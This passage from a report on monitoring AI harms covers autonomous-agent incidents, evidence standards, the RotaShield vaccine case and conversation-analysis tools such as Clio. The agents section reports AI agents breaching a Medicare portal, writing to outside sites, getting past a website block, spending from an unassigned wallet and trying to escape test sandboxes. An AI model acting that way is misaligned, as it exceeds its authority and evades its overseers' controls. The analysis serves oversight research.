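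Mistaken arrests can be counted per search or per arrest that follows a match. A department that runs thousands of searches for minor leads but rarely arrests anyone will have a low rate per search, even if a third of its arrests are mistaken. The rate per arrest would be more useful to a judge deciding how far to trust a match. A department could estimate that rate by having an outside team re-investigate a random sample of arrests that followed a match, including some that ended in a guilty plea.

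Any such rate would need to be compared with the rate for human witnesses, who also pick out the wrong people. In a properly run identity parade, the police mix one suspect with several people they know to be innocent, so researchers can count how often witnesses choose one of those innocent people. This gives a partial error rate for witnesses, but not the number of wrongful arrests that follow. Comparing witnesses with facial recognition would require following both kinds of identification to the end of the case.

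### Autonomous agents

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, often by using a web browser or writing and running programs. They can harm people who have never used them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agent accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

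Documents that an Australian minister released in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order, show how long it took for the news to travel:

- 19 June: the agent breaches the portal.
- 12 August: OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date, after looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- 10 September: OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public.
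- 11 September: staff at Services Australia see the email.
- 15 September: they confirm the weakness in the portal.

The prime minister's office heard about the breach three months after it happened and nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so the breach is weak evidence about how agents sold to the public behave. It is better evidence about detection, since Services Australia appears to have learned of the breach only because OpenAI searched its own logs and decided to contact the agency.

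OpenAI began publishing such cases on 16 September, with six reports and a voluntary policy in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. "Misalignment" here means a model did something its developer had not authorised and would not have wanted. Ten days earlier, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI had admitted not disclosing an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Outside researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on an old German wiki for software developers and used its edit history to reconstruct what had happened.

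*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that 19 cases had been published by mid-October. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked its first request. In another, a model needed something for a test and paid for it from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it.

The number of published cases tripled in a month because OpenAI was still finding and publishing old ones, so the increase doesn't mean that agents were misbehaving three times as often. Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, and the four that OpenAI added in the week of Forlini's report all dated from June. The small number of cases since June also doesn't show that the problem has gone away, because OpenAI may not have found later ones yet. OpenAI says it has since tightened its controls and cut models off from the live internet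 during training and testing.

Other counts from the same period are much larger.

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 19 | Cases OpenAI had published by mid-October |
| More than 100 | Organisations OpenAI had notified by 26 September |
| Tens of thousands | Episodes under investigation at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere in late September |

The middle figure comes from TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), and the largest comes from anonymous sources quoted in Mills's *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026). The tens of thousands of incidents include failed attempts and tests in which the companies tried to make their models misbehave. Mills says most of the incidents are not known to have caused any harm outside the companies.

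These counts can all be right, but they would give very different rates. Suppose OpenAI reviewed 2 billion runs. Nineteen cases would be about 1 in every 100 million runs. If 20,000 of the episodes under investigation were OpenAI's, the rate would be 1 in 100,000. Neither figure would be the chance of harm, and a case is not the same as a run. The thousands of posts on the German wiki make up one episode, and the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face in July involved hundreds of agents.

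Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape from a secure testing environment in 1.5% of test runs, Mills reports. The figure, which Anthropic published, has a clear denominator, but it covers only runs in which the model couldn't complete the task without escaping, so it doesn't apply to ordinary customers' tasks.

Published cases establish that agents have broken into outside systems without being asked to, and they can show a security team what to look for. They can't put an upper limit on how often this happens or how severe it gets. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from a research organisation that tests AI models, warns that companies may have failed to report or even notice much more severe incidents. In the hospital bed case, the AI model that OpenAI used to grade the agent's work did not consistently treat the agent's behaviour as a problem.

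### How the settings compare

The table separates chatbot advice from medical devices because device makers have reporting duties that most chatbot companies don't. It covers the United States, except for autonomous agents, whose targets can be anywhere.

| | Who notices the error? | Who must report it? | Is use counted? | Is the human error rate known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice from chatbots | Often nobody | Usually nobody | Only roughly, from surveys | No |
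| AI medical devices | Clinicians, if the error becomes visible | Manufacturers and hospitals | Not in the FDA's reports | For some tasks, such as reading mammograms |
| Invented citations | Opposing lawyers and judges | Usually nobody, but judges often write about it | No | Not measured, but probably close to zero |
| Facial recognition | The person arrested, or their lawyer | Nobody nationally | No national total | Partly, from identity parades |
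| Autonomous agents | Mostly the developer, from its logs | Mostly voluntary so far | By developers, but rarely published | No obvious comparison |

Driverless cars do much better on all four points than any of the settings in the table. Crashes are hard to miss, companies must report them, Waymo publishes its mileage, and researchers know how often human drivers crash.

Outsiders seem to notice most of the errors that become public. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 cases from the AI Incident Database and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the other 95%. But the database will miss many errors that companies find and fix quietly, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge. With agents, developers may well notice more errors than outsiders do, because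 the developer has a record of every step, while the owner of a website that an agent hacked may see only unusual traffic.

The number of known errors is therefore a poor way to rank these settings by harm. Courts have the most, with more than 2,000 decisions, mainly because lawyers are paid to find fault with each other's filings. Facial recognition has only about a dozen known wrongful arrests, but each did more damage than most fake citations. Few cases of dangerous medical advice are known, because a doctor treating a sick baby, for example, is unlikely to ask what a chatbot told the parents.

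## Whether to monitor before harm is proven

Governments have to decide what to do about AI products before anyone has established whether the products cause serious harm across a whole population. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their effects builds up slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

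Close monitoring offers a possible way out, because people can keep using a product while researchers collect the missing evidence. The case for starting before anyone has proved harm has five premises:

1. Existing studies could have missed serious harm.
2. Use of AI products spreads faster than evidence about them.
3. Some of the harm would be hard to reverse.
4. As everyone adopts AI, researchers run out of non-users to compare users with.
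5. Monitoring costs far less than restricting the products.

The argument also needs an unstated premise, which is that monitoring would find the harm and somebody would then act on it.

### What small studies can't detect

As explained in the first section, a study of *n* people that finds no cases of a harm can't rule out a true rate of up to about 3/*n* (the "rule of three").

Drug companies use the rule for side effects discovered only after a drug's release. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators tell them to estimate the frequency of these side effects from the size of the earlier trials, not from the number of reports. When someone claims that a treatment had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how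 long.

A clean record can be even less informative when it covers only a few trials. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which made nine successful flights before it was destroyed in 1986. Even if each flight had a 28% chance of disaster, there would be about a 5% chance of nine successes in a row.

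For harms that can happen at any moment, the size of a study is best measured in person-years. Following 100 people for a year gives 100 person-years, and so does following 1,200 people for a month. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a trial of ChatGPT, followed 981 people for four weeks, or about 75 person-years (981 × 28 ÷ 365).

Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people suffer some severe outcome each year, close to the world suicide rate, and that a chatbot doubles the risk.

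| | Four-week trial | 100,000 people for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Person-years | 75 | 100,000 |
| Expected cases if the chatbot has no effect | 0.0075 | 10 |
| Expected cases if the chatbot doubles the risk | 0.015 | 20 |

In the larger study, chance alone would produce 16 or more cases just under 5% of the time. If the risk had doubled, there would be 16 or more about 84% of the time, so researchers would probably notice. The four-week trial would most likely have no cases either way. Finding none would rule out only rates above 3/75, or 4 cases per 100 people a year, which is 400 times the normal rate. (The researchers weren't looking for rare outcomes.)

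The figure of 100,000 person-years applies only if researchers already know the background rate. The randomised trial sketched earlier would need about 480,000 people, because the number of cases in its comparison group also varies by chance. But chatbot users may differ from the people on whom a known rate is based. An excess of cases would therefore be a signal, meaning a pattern strong enough to justify an investigation but not to establish the cause.

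ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users together accumulate 100,000 person-years of exposure roughly every hour. That is ample exposure to study, but researchers lack a record of who used the chatbot and what happened to them afterwards.

Existing studies could easily have missed a rare, severe harm, but they are less likely to have missed a common one. If 10% of people normally develop some problem within a month and a product doubles the risk, a trial with 500 people in each group should find about 50 cases among those who don't use the product and 100 among those who do. That difference is much too large to be due to chance. If chatbots harm a large share of their users, decent trials should show it.

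### The RotaShield vaccine

In a well-documented case from medicine, monitoring found a harm that trials had missed. In August 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In the trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants given a placebo had developed intussusception, a blockage in which the bowel folds in on itself. The difference could easily have been due to chance.

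Officials nevertheless listed intussusception as a possible side effect and recommended watching for it after the vaccine's release, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*. They also created a search term for it in VAERS, the national database where doctors, manufacturers and parents can report bad outcomes after a vaccination.

By 7 July 1999, VAERS had 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants, according to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a notice that the US public health agency published that month. This was not obviously too many. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and intussusception normally put 51 in every 100,000 infants in hospital each year. For the week after each dose, that gives:

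- 1,500,000 × 7 ÷ 365 ≈ 28,800 infant-years
- 28,800 × 51 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 15 cases

About 15 infants would therefore have fallen ill within a week of a dose by coincidence. VAERS had only 11 such cases among infants vaccinated before June.

The CDC knew that VAERS misses many cases, so although comparing these two numbers revealed nothing wrong, it looked at two other sources. At a Californian healthcare provider that had records of both doses and diagnoses, the rate in the week after a dose was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, against 45 among infants who had never had the vaccine. In Minnesota the rate in that week was 292. These post-dose rates were based on one case in California and three in Minnesota.

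The CDC wrote that the data "suggest but do not establish" that the vaccine was the cause, but it still recommended postponing vaccinations until November. Waiting carried little risk because the rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country, and better data would be available before then.

The better data confirmed the suspicion. According to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, the risk of intussusception was 20 to 30 times higher than normal in the two weeks after the first dose. That came to one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants. At that rate, the 10,054 infants vaccinated in the trials would have had only one or two extra cases, too few to distinguish from chance. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

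This was probably a success for American infants. Rotavirus killed about 20 children a year in the United States, where most children with severe diarrhoea could get rehydration treatment, but it killed an estimated 600,000 a year worldwide. *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* notes that the withdrawal delayed efforts to protect children elsewhere, and *Rotavirus Vaccines* describes the years of further research before regulators licensed a replacement.

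The manufacturer of RotaTeq, one of the replacements, ran a trial with about 70,000 infants, mainly to check for this side effect. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, explain that even a trial this large could not prove the vaccine harmless. They expected only about eight cases among 60,000 infants, so they aimed to rule out a more than tenfold increase in risk.

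Monitoring after release then found that RotaTeq and another new vaccine, Rotarix, carried a smaller risk of about 1 to 6 extra cases per 100,000 infants. *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* reports that the recommendations to use them stayed the same because the benefits outweighed this risk. So monitoring can find real harm without leading to a ban.

RotaShield was much easier to monitor than a chatbot. X-rays confirmed all 15 reported cases, most of the infants fell ill within days, and the manufacturer knew how many doses it had shipped. In the CDC's investigations, fewer than 13% of infants had received the vaccine, so there were many unvaccinated infants for comparison. A chatbot might contribute to a depression that develops over a year in someone whose chatbot use no doctor has recorded. The vaccine's history is good evidence that trials can miss a serious harm, but weaker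 evidence that monitoring would catch one caused by AI.

### Fast adoption and slow research

People have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, according to Bengio and colleagues. Over half the population uses it in some countries, but the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, Orben and Matias (2025) argue that research can't keep up with products that change every week. A University of Cambridge summary of their article describes a cycle that makes the problem worse. Technology companies spend too little on safety research, leaving it to independent scientists who lack money and data. Good evidence then arrives late or not at all, so governments struggle to regulate, and companies have even less reason to pay for research.

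The medical trial by Bean and colleagues is an example of the delay, since it tested outdated models. But an old study can still be useful if the problem is how people use a product, as it seems to have been in the Turkish school experiment.

Monitoring results also go out of date, because a harm rate measured in spring may not apply to a model released in autumn. But with monitoring, the means of measuring are already in place when the new model arrives. A company that grades a random sample of conversations every week can compare the weeks before and after a release. A research team that starts from nothing may need a year just to get funding and data.

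Some people distrust this urgency because parents and politicians also worried about radio, comic books and video games, and a programme that looks for harm from AI could feed another moral panic. Orben, who has studied such panics, recommends starting to collect data years earlier, before anyone is panicking. Otherwise, according to an account published by Future, politicians demand answers before the research exists, scientists hurry to provide them, and the media and politicians then seize on weak results.

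This seems a good answer as long as people report the data carefully. The World Happiness Report (2026) warns that policies based on overstated evidence can do unintended harm. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From social media to artificial intelligence*, want researchers to address the recurring faults of earlier work on young people and the internet before many new studies on AI repeat them. The OECD monitor's 77 matches for chatbots and self-harm, for example, contained only three individual cases, so publishing the total without checking it could have led to misleading headlines.

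Refusing to collect data has its own drawback, because people who believe a product has hurt them won't wait quietly for researchers to study the problem. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes how they can feel unheard and even gaslit when experts tell them there is no evidence.

### Harm that is hard to reverse

A death is irreversible, but the defect that contributed to it may be easy to fix. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice about painkillers, its developer can change the model for every user overnight, which makers of vaccines and cars can't do with their products. For plain errors like these, the amount of irreversible harm depends mostly on how many people get hurt before anyone notices.

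Other harms might persist after their cause is removed. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) call this hysteresis in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*. For example, someone whose mental health has collapsed may not recover just by giving up the app that triggered the collapse.

If a student has let a chatbot do two years of mathematics homework, banning the chatbot won't teach them the material they missed, although extra lessons might. A company that stopped hiring juniors can start again, but it will be short of experienced staff for several years.

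Institutions also adapt to a technology, which makes it harder to change, as David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a hospital can easily cancel a pilot of an AI system that reads scans. After using the system for ten years, the hospital may no longer employ enough radiologists to read them without it.

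Monitoring eases Collingridge's dilemma by helping people learn about a technology's effects sooner, but it can't make the technology easier to change. Withdrawing a product may also hurt people, as it did when the companion chatbot Soulmate closed and its users grieved. The dilemma gives the strongest reason to monitor early when the harm involves deaths, lost schooling or jobs that employers have reorganised around AI, and little reason when it is a bad answer that a developer can fix the next day.

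### The lesson of social media

Starting research late can make a product's effects hard to establish, as it has with social media. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe the research on social media's effects as still inconclusive after some two decades. They consider it essentially impossible to find non-users who resemble the general population, now that nearly 5 billion people use social media.

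Researchers therefore often ask people who already use social media to stop for a few weeks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example of why this can badly understate an effect. Suppose people who have used the language app Duolingo for years stop for one week. They will still speak the language nearly as well, but it would be wrong to conclude that the app had taught them nothing.

A short trial can even show the opposite of the long-term effect. Long-term smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial judged by those outcomes would make smoking look good for people.

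Another difficulty is that people influence each other. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* points out that in a typical trial, one person quits social media while their friends keep using it. Such a trial can't show what would happen if everyone quit. A teenager who quits alone may feel left out, but if the whole class quit, they might start meeting in the park.

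Such knock-on effects can be larger than the direct effect. During an American election, Facebook let some users tell others that they had voted and see how many people had done the same. This produced about 60,000 extra votes among those users and another 280,000 through their friends, so a study of only those users would have missed more than four-fifths of the effect. Knock-on effects may be smaller for AI, because people mostly talk to chatbots alone, but a student's decision to use AI for homework probably depends on whether classmates do.

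Facebook's early rollout was one of the better opportunities to study social media, and it won't return. The site opened to American colleges a few at a time, so researchers could later compare the mental health of students at colleges that already had it and at colleges still waiting. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) says that platforms never had to monitor or report harms systematically. As a result, policymakers saw little of what was happening until there was a crisis.

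How far AI will follow this path depends on which comparison researchers need. Comparing users with non-users is getting harder in countries where most people use chatbots, because the remaining non-users will increasingly be unusual in some way, such as being very old or strongly opposed to AI. Companies can still compare versions of a product at any time by giving a new safety feature to a random half of their users. Researchers can also continue to make useful comparisons when schools change their rules or services go down for a day.

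If a government can afford to collect only one new kind of data now, it should probably be data on use, because nobody will be able to reconstruct later who was using which chatbot in 2026, or for what. The study of Chinese students already had this problem, because it relied on teenagers' memories. Countries already register deaths and hospital admissions, so researchers will still be able to look those up in 2035.

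### What monitoring costs

Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their AI systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation limits how they go about it, for example by requiring them to document risks and report incidents. Monitoring falls under process regulation, which usually costs far less. Casper and colleagues see little downside to requiring developers to register large models, beyond some companies doing unnecessary paperwork, a risk they call "practically negligible".

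Badly designed reporting can defeat its own purpose. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that broad or vague duties may discourage companies from taking part or leave the regulator with too many poor reports. They would start by requiring reports of a few severe, narrowly defined events and leave the rest voluntary. In the Stanford HAI brief, the same researchers argue that such reporting doesn't necessarily require massive new spending or a new agency.

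Even a cheap system can strain a regulator's budget, though. According to Gailmard and colleagues, the US government's AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon's investment in Anthropic alone was worth $4 billion. The companies can easily afford monitoring, but Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop warn in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality. They also note that companies will not want competitors to see data on who uses their products.

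Privacy is a more serious objection to monitoring than cost. To learn how chatbots respond to suicidal users, a person or a program has to examine some of the most private things people write. Stein and colleagues suggest asking users to donate their conversations, or analysing conversations in ways that protect users' identities. But people who donate may differ from those who don't. And if users know that somebody may be reading, some will stop confiding in the chatbot, which could hurt the people monitoring is supposed to protect.

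But much useful monitoring doesn't require reading conversations. A hospital can ask patients whether they followed a chatbot's advice, and a city can count robotaxi crashes. Privacy is a good reason to collect as little data as possible for a stated purpose, but it doesn't justify collecting none.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticizes the strong form of the precautionary principle, under which governments restrict anything that might be dangerous until somebody proves it safe. He argues that the principle contradicts itself because restrictions can be dangerous too, so it also forbids them. RotaShield's withdrawal is one example of such a restriction, and a ban on chatbots for people who have nobody else to talk to would be another.

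Monitoring mostly avoids this criticism because people can keep using the product, though a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary restriction. Monitoring almost certainly costs less than restricting a popular product, but it is worthwhile only if it is also better than doing nothing.

### A worked example

The value of information is economists' term for the benefit of learning something before making a decision. In an invented example, a product has a 10% chance of doing harm that costs 100, in any unit. A remedy, such as keeping children off the product, would prevent all of the harm and cost 20. Monitoring costs 1 and would show whether the product is harmful in time for the remedy to work.

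| Policy | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the remedy now | 20 | 20 |
| Do nothing | 10% × 100 | 10 |
| Monitor perfectly | 1 + 10% × 20 | 3 |
| Monitor with 70% detection and 10% false alarms | 1 + 10% × (70% × 20 + 30% × 100) + 90% × 10% × 20 | 7.2 |
| Monitor too poorly to act on the results | 1 + 10% × 100 | 11 |

The product is probably harmless, so applying the remedy now would be wasteful. But a 10% chance of harm is enough to justify monitoring, even if monitoring misses 30% of real harms. This is the main reason that monitoring a product requires much weaker evidence than restricting it.

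In the fourth row, monitoring has a 7% chance of raising a true alarm and a 9% chance of raising a false one, so only 44% of alarms would be true. Acting on an alarm still makes sense, because a 44% chance of preventing harm worth 100 is worth more than the 20 that the remedy costs. The CDC was in a similar position in July 1999, when it acted on evidence that it called inconclusive.

The best choice depends on the chance of harm, which is usually what people disagree about. With 70% detection and 10% false alarms, monitoring is better than doing nothing if the chance is above about 5%, and better than applying the remedy now if it is below about 40%. People who put the chance at 10% and 30% should therefore both monitor, though someone who puts it at 1% should not monitor at this price and accuracy.

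The speed of monitoring also matters. If half of the harm happens before the alarm, perfectly accurate monitoring costs 8 on average, which is still better than doing nothing. Equally slow but less accurate monitoring, with 70% detection and 10% false alarms, would cost 10.7, which is slightly worse than doing nothing.

The RotaTeq trial gives some idea of what good monitoring can achieve. Before it began, Heyse and colleagues simulated their rules for stopping it early. The rules had about a 6% chance of stopping the trial if the vaccine was safe, and at least an 85% chance if it was as risky as RotaShield. In the example, monitoring of that quality would cost about 5.3. Any such figures for AI products would be guesses at present, and monitoring is probably less accurate for a harm like depression than for a blocked bowel.

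The example adds up everybody's costs, but the company and its users don't share them equally. Suppose the company would pay for the monitoring and the remedy, but lawsuits would make it pay for only a tenth of the harm. It wouldn't spend 20 on a remedy to save itself 10, so knowing about the harm is worth nothing to it. It may prefer not to know, since a written record of the problem could help people suing it. This is a reason for governments to require monitoring rather than leave it to companies.

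### How much evidence to demand

People who argue about evidence and AI policy disagree less about monitoring than their language suggests. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, write that "highly committal policy" should rest on strong evidence of risk. They worry that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. But they recommend monitoring AI products after release and setting up a system for reporting harm.

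Casper and colleagues criticize this paper's milestones as "unworkably vague" and say that five of its seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to industry. Their main argument is that requiring evidence before regulating can block the rules that would produce that evidence. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive regulation, but they think it strengthens the case for process regulation, because investigating is more useful when less is known. Their 15 recommended policies include monitoring reports and incident reporting, so both papers support the kind of monitoring discussed here.

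Arvind Narayanan, one of the seventeen, and Sayash Kapoor are known for their scepticism about forecasts of AI catastrophe. Casper and colleagues quote their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), which rejects estimates of the probability of disaster from AGI (AI that can do most things people can) because there are no past data to calibrate them. If they are right, a worked example like the one above is useless for that kind of risk. The lack of past data is less of a problem for deployed products, where such data exist or could be collected. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should make reducing uncertainty a goal, partly by monitoring how people use AI and how it fails.

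Some people who want more regulation worry that companies could use monitoring to delay action. A company under pressure to protect teenagers could announce a three-year study and change nothing until it was over. Casper and colleagues describe how tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research this way. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

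In the last row of the worked example, nobody acts on what the monitoring finds, and it costs more than doing nothing. The obvious safeguard is to decide in advance which findings will lead to which actions, and by when. In the RotaTeq trial, the designers specified beforehand how many more cases among vaccinated infants than among the others would count as unsafe, and an independent board checked the numbers as they came in. For a chatbot, a regulator could require the company to withdraw a new model if the share of dangerous replies in a random sample rose above an agreed level for two weeks.

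Orben and Matias go further by proposing "minimum viable evidence". Panels of experts, members of the public or people affected by a technology would decide how much evidence of harm is enough to start testing remedies. Researchers would then test remedies while still studying the harm. If a company obstructed independent research and hid its own safety tests, the panel would require less evidence against it.

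Lowering the bar in this way would give companies a reason to cooperate, and a company that withholds its test results may well be hiding a problem. But obstruction is weak evidence that a particular product is dangerous, and a lower bar would produce more false alarms. The proposal is easier to defend because meeting the bar would lead only to tests of remedies, not directly to a ban.

Monitoring also does not justify skipping tests before release when an organisation could easily wait. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) argues that police forces should have independent evidence for each specific use of general-purpose AI before they deploy it. This is reasonable for police, who can delay using a new tool and whose mistakes can put an innocent person in jail. For chatbots that already have hundreds of millions of users, it is too late to gather evidence before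 release, except for new models and features. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends a more flexible approach in which governments act on the best evidence available, state what they don't know, monitor the results and revise their rules.

A low-cost remedy also does not have to wait for monitoring. If the remedy in the worked example cost 2 instead of 20, applying it now would cost 2, while monitoring first, with 70% detection and 10% false alarms, would cost 4.3. Showing suicidal users a crisis line number seems to be such a remedy. But some users felt rejected when a chatbot did little more than that, so it would be worth checking afterwards whether the message helped.

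## How to build a monitoring programme

A monitoring programme has five steps: choosing the harms to count, choosing the data, looking for signals, testing whether the product is the cause, and acting on the results. Suppose a company wants to monitor a companion chatbot that talks to teenagers as a friend would and remembers what they tell it. The chatbot has a million weekly users aged 13 to 17. (The chatbot and all figures about it are invented.)

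### Choosing what to count

The company could worry about dozens of harms, so it needs a way to check that it hasn't overlooked a whole type. Rao and colleagues drew their six monitoring categories from three workshops and 87 papers. The table lists a question about the chatbot for each category.

| Category | What it covers | Question about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | How often does it reply unsafely when a user mentions self-harm? |
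| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | How many hours a month is the link to a crisis line broken? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | What share of users chat after midnight on a school night? |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | How many of 1,000 test attempts to get round the age filter succeed? |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and rules | What share of accounts belong to children under 13? |
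| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people's lives | Do teenagers have fewer close friends than they would without it? |

Each question then needs the four parts described earlier: subjects, opportunity, event and timeframe. The first question might become "When users aged 13 to 17 mention self-harm, in how many conversations a week does the chatbot give a reply that clinicians would grade as unsafe?"

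The company can answer the first five questions, at least roughly, from its own records and tests. It can't answer the sixth that way, because the answer depends on how teenagers would have lived without the chatbot. The chatbot could also affect teenagers who have never used it, if their friends stay at home to talk to it.

Rao and colleagues found the widest range of challenges in human factors. For example, companies often don't know who their users are or what those users want. The paper doesn't rank the categories by difficulty, but large-scale impacts are probably the hardest to monitor. Researchers have yet to agree on how to measure an AI system's effect on well-being, and a small loss spread across thousands of people may never produce an incident that anyone would report. A developer that lets people download its model also loses track of what they do with it.

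The company can still answer part of a large question by measuring, for example, how many hours a week its users spend with friends. It should also count at least one benefit, such as how many users talk to an adult after the chatbot suggests it. Otherwise it could not tell whether a safety measure had done more harm than good.

### Choosing the data

Five kinds of data could help to answer these questions.

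| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Company logs | What users and the chatbot wrote, and when | Life offline, and everyone who doesn't use the product |
| Adverse event reports | Harm that somebody noticed and linked to the chatbot | Unreported harm, and the number of users |
| Repeated surveys | How users and non-users change from year to year | Rare harms, and anything people won't admit |
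| A cohort that donates its chats | One person's conversations and mood over time | People who refuse to take part |
| Health records | Diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital admissions | Distress that no doctor hears about, and usually chatbot use |

A girl who has stopped seeing her friends might appear as an enthusiastic user in the logs, as lonely in a survey, and not at all in the health records.

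Companies tend to rely on automated analysis of their logs because it is fast and cheap, but it misses many problems, even technical faults. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which 38.3% of incidents were reported by people rather than automated monitors.

### Analysing logs without reading them

A company's users have far too many conversations for staff to read, and most users would hate having them read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to monitor conversations without employing people to read them. The tool, also called Clio and since renamed Anthropic Insights, uses language models to summarise conversations and shows analysts only the patterns.

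Suppose a girl asks the companion chatbot how to tell her parents that she failed a chemistry exam. A tool like Clio would process the conversation as follows:

1. A language model writes a short description, such as "wants help telling parents about a bad exam result", and leaves out her name and school.
2. Software groups the description with similar ones from other conversations.
3. The tool discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
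4. A second model gives each remaining group a title and summary, again without private details.
5. A third model reads the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

The analyst sees a group called something like "Difficult conversations with parents", along with its size.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. They also checked an analysis of 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final summaries. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so cost should not stop a large company from doing this.

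An analyst using Clio doesn't have to know in advance what to look for. In one case, it revealed many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the pattern across accounts showed that somebody was running a network of automated accounts.

Clio is much worse at finding rare events, because it discards small groups. If the companion chatbot persuaded one boy to stop taking his insulin, Clio would probably drop his conversation at step 3. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio can't prove that a pattern is absent.

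Clio's privacy protection also has limits. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial patient chats they targeted. Outside testers who audited Clio's privacy for Anthropic had failed to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit assumed too weak an attacker.

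When Anthropic investigates misuse, it also switches off steps 3 and 5, and a few authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. Clio's existence therefore does not mean that nobody at the company can read users' conversations.

### Risky patterns in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to study disempowerment, which they define as an AI system leading people to believe false things about the world, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment.

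The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. For example, a conversation would count as severe for distorted beliefs if Claude told a user that they were right about a government plot.

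| Finding | Share of conversations | About 1 in |
|---|---|---|
| User severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis | 0.3% | 300 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on it | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

These shares are small, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

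Potential for disempowerment would probably be more common in conversations with a companion chatbot than with Claude. About 40% of the Claude conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of any kind, compared with about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle.

The severe ratings are the rarest and the least certain. When the researchers compared the model's ratings with people's, over 95% were within one level of each other. That is easy to achieve on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the conversations rated severe were severe.

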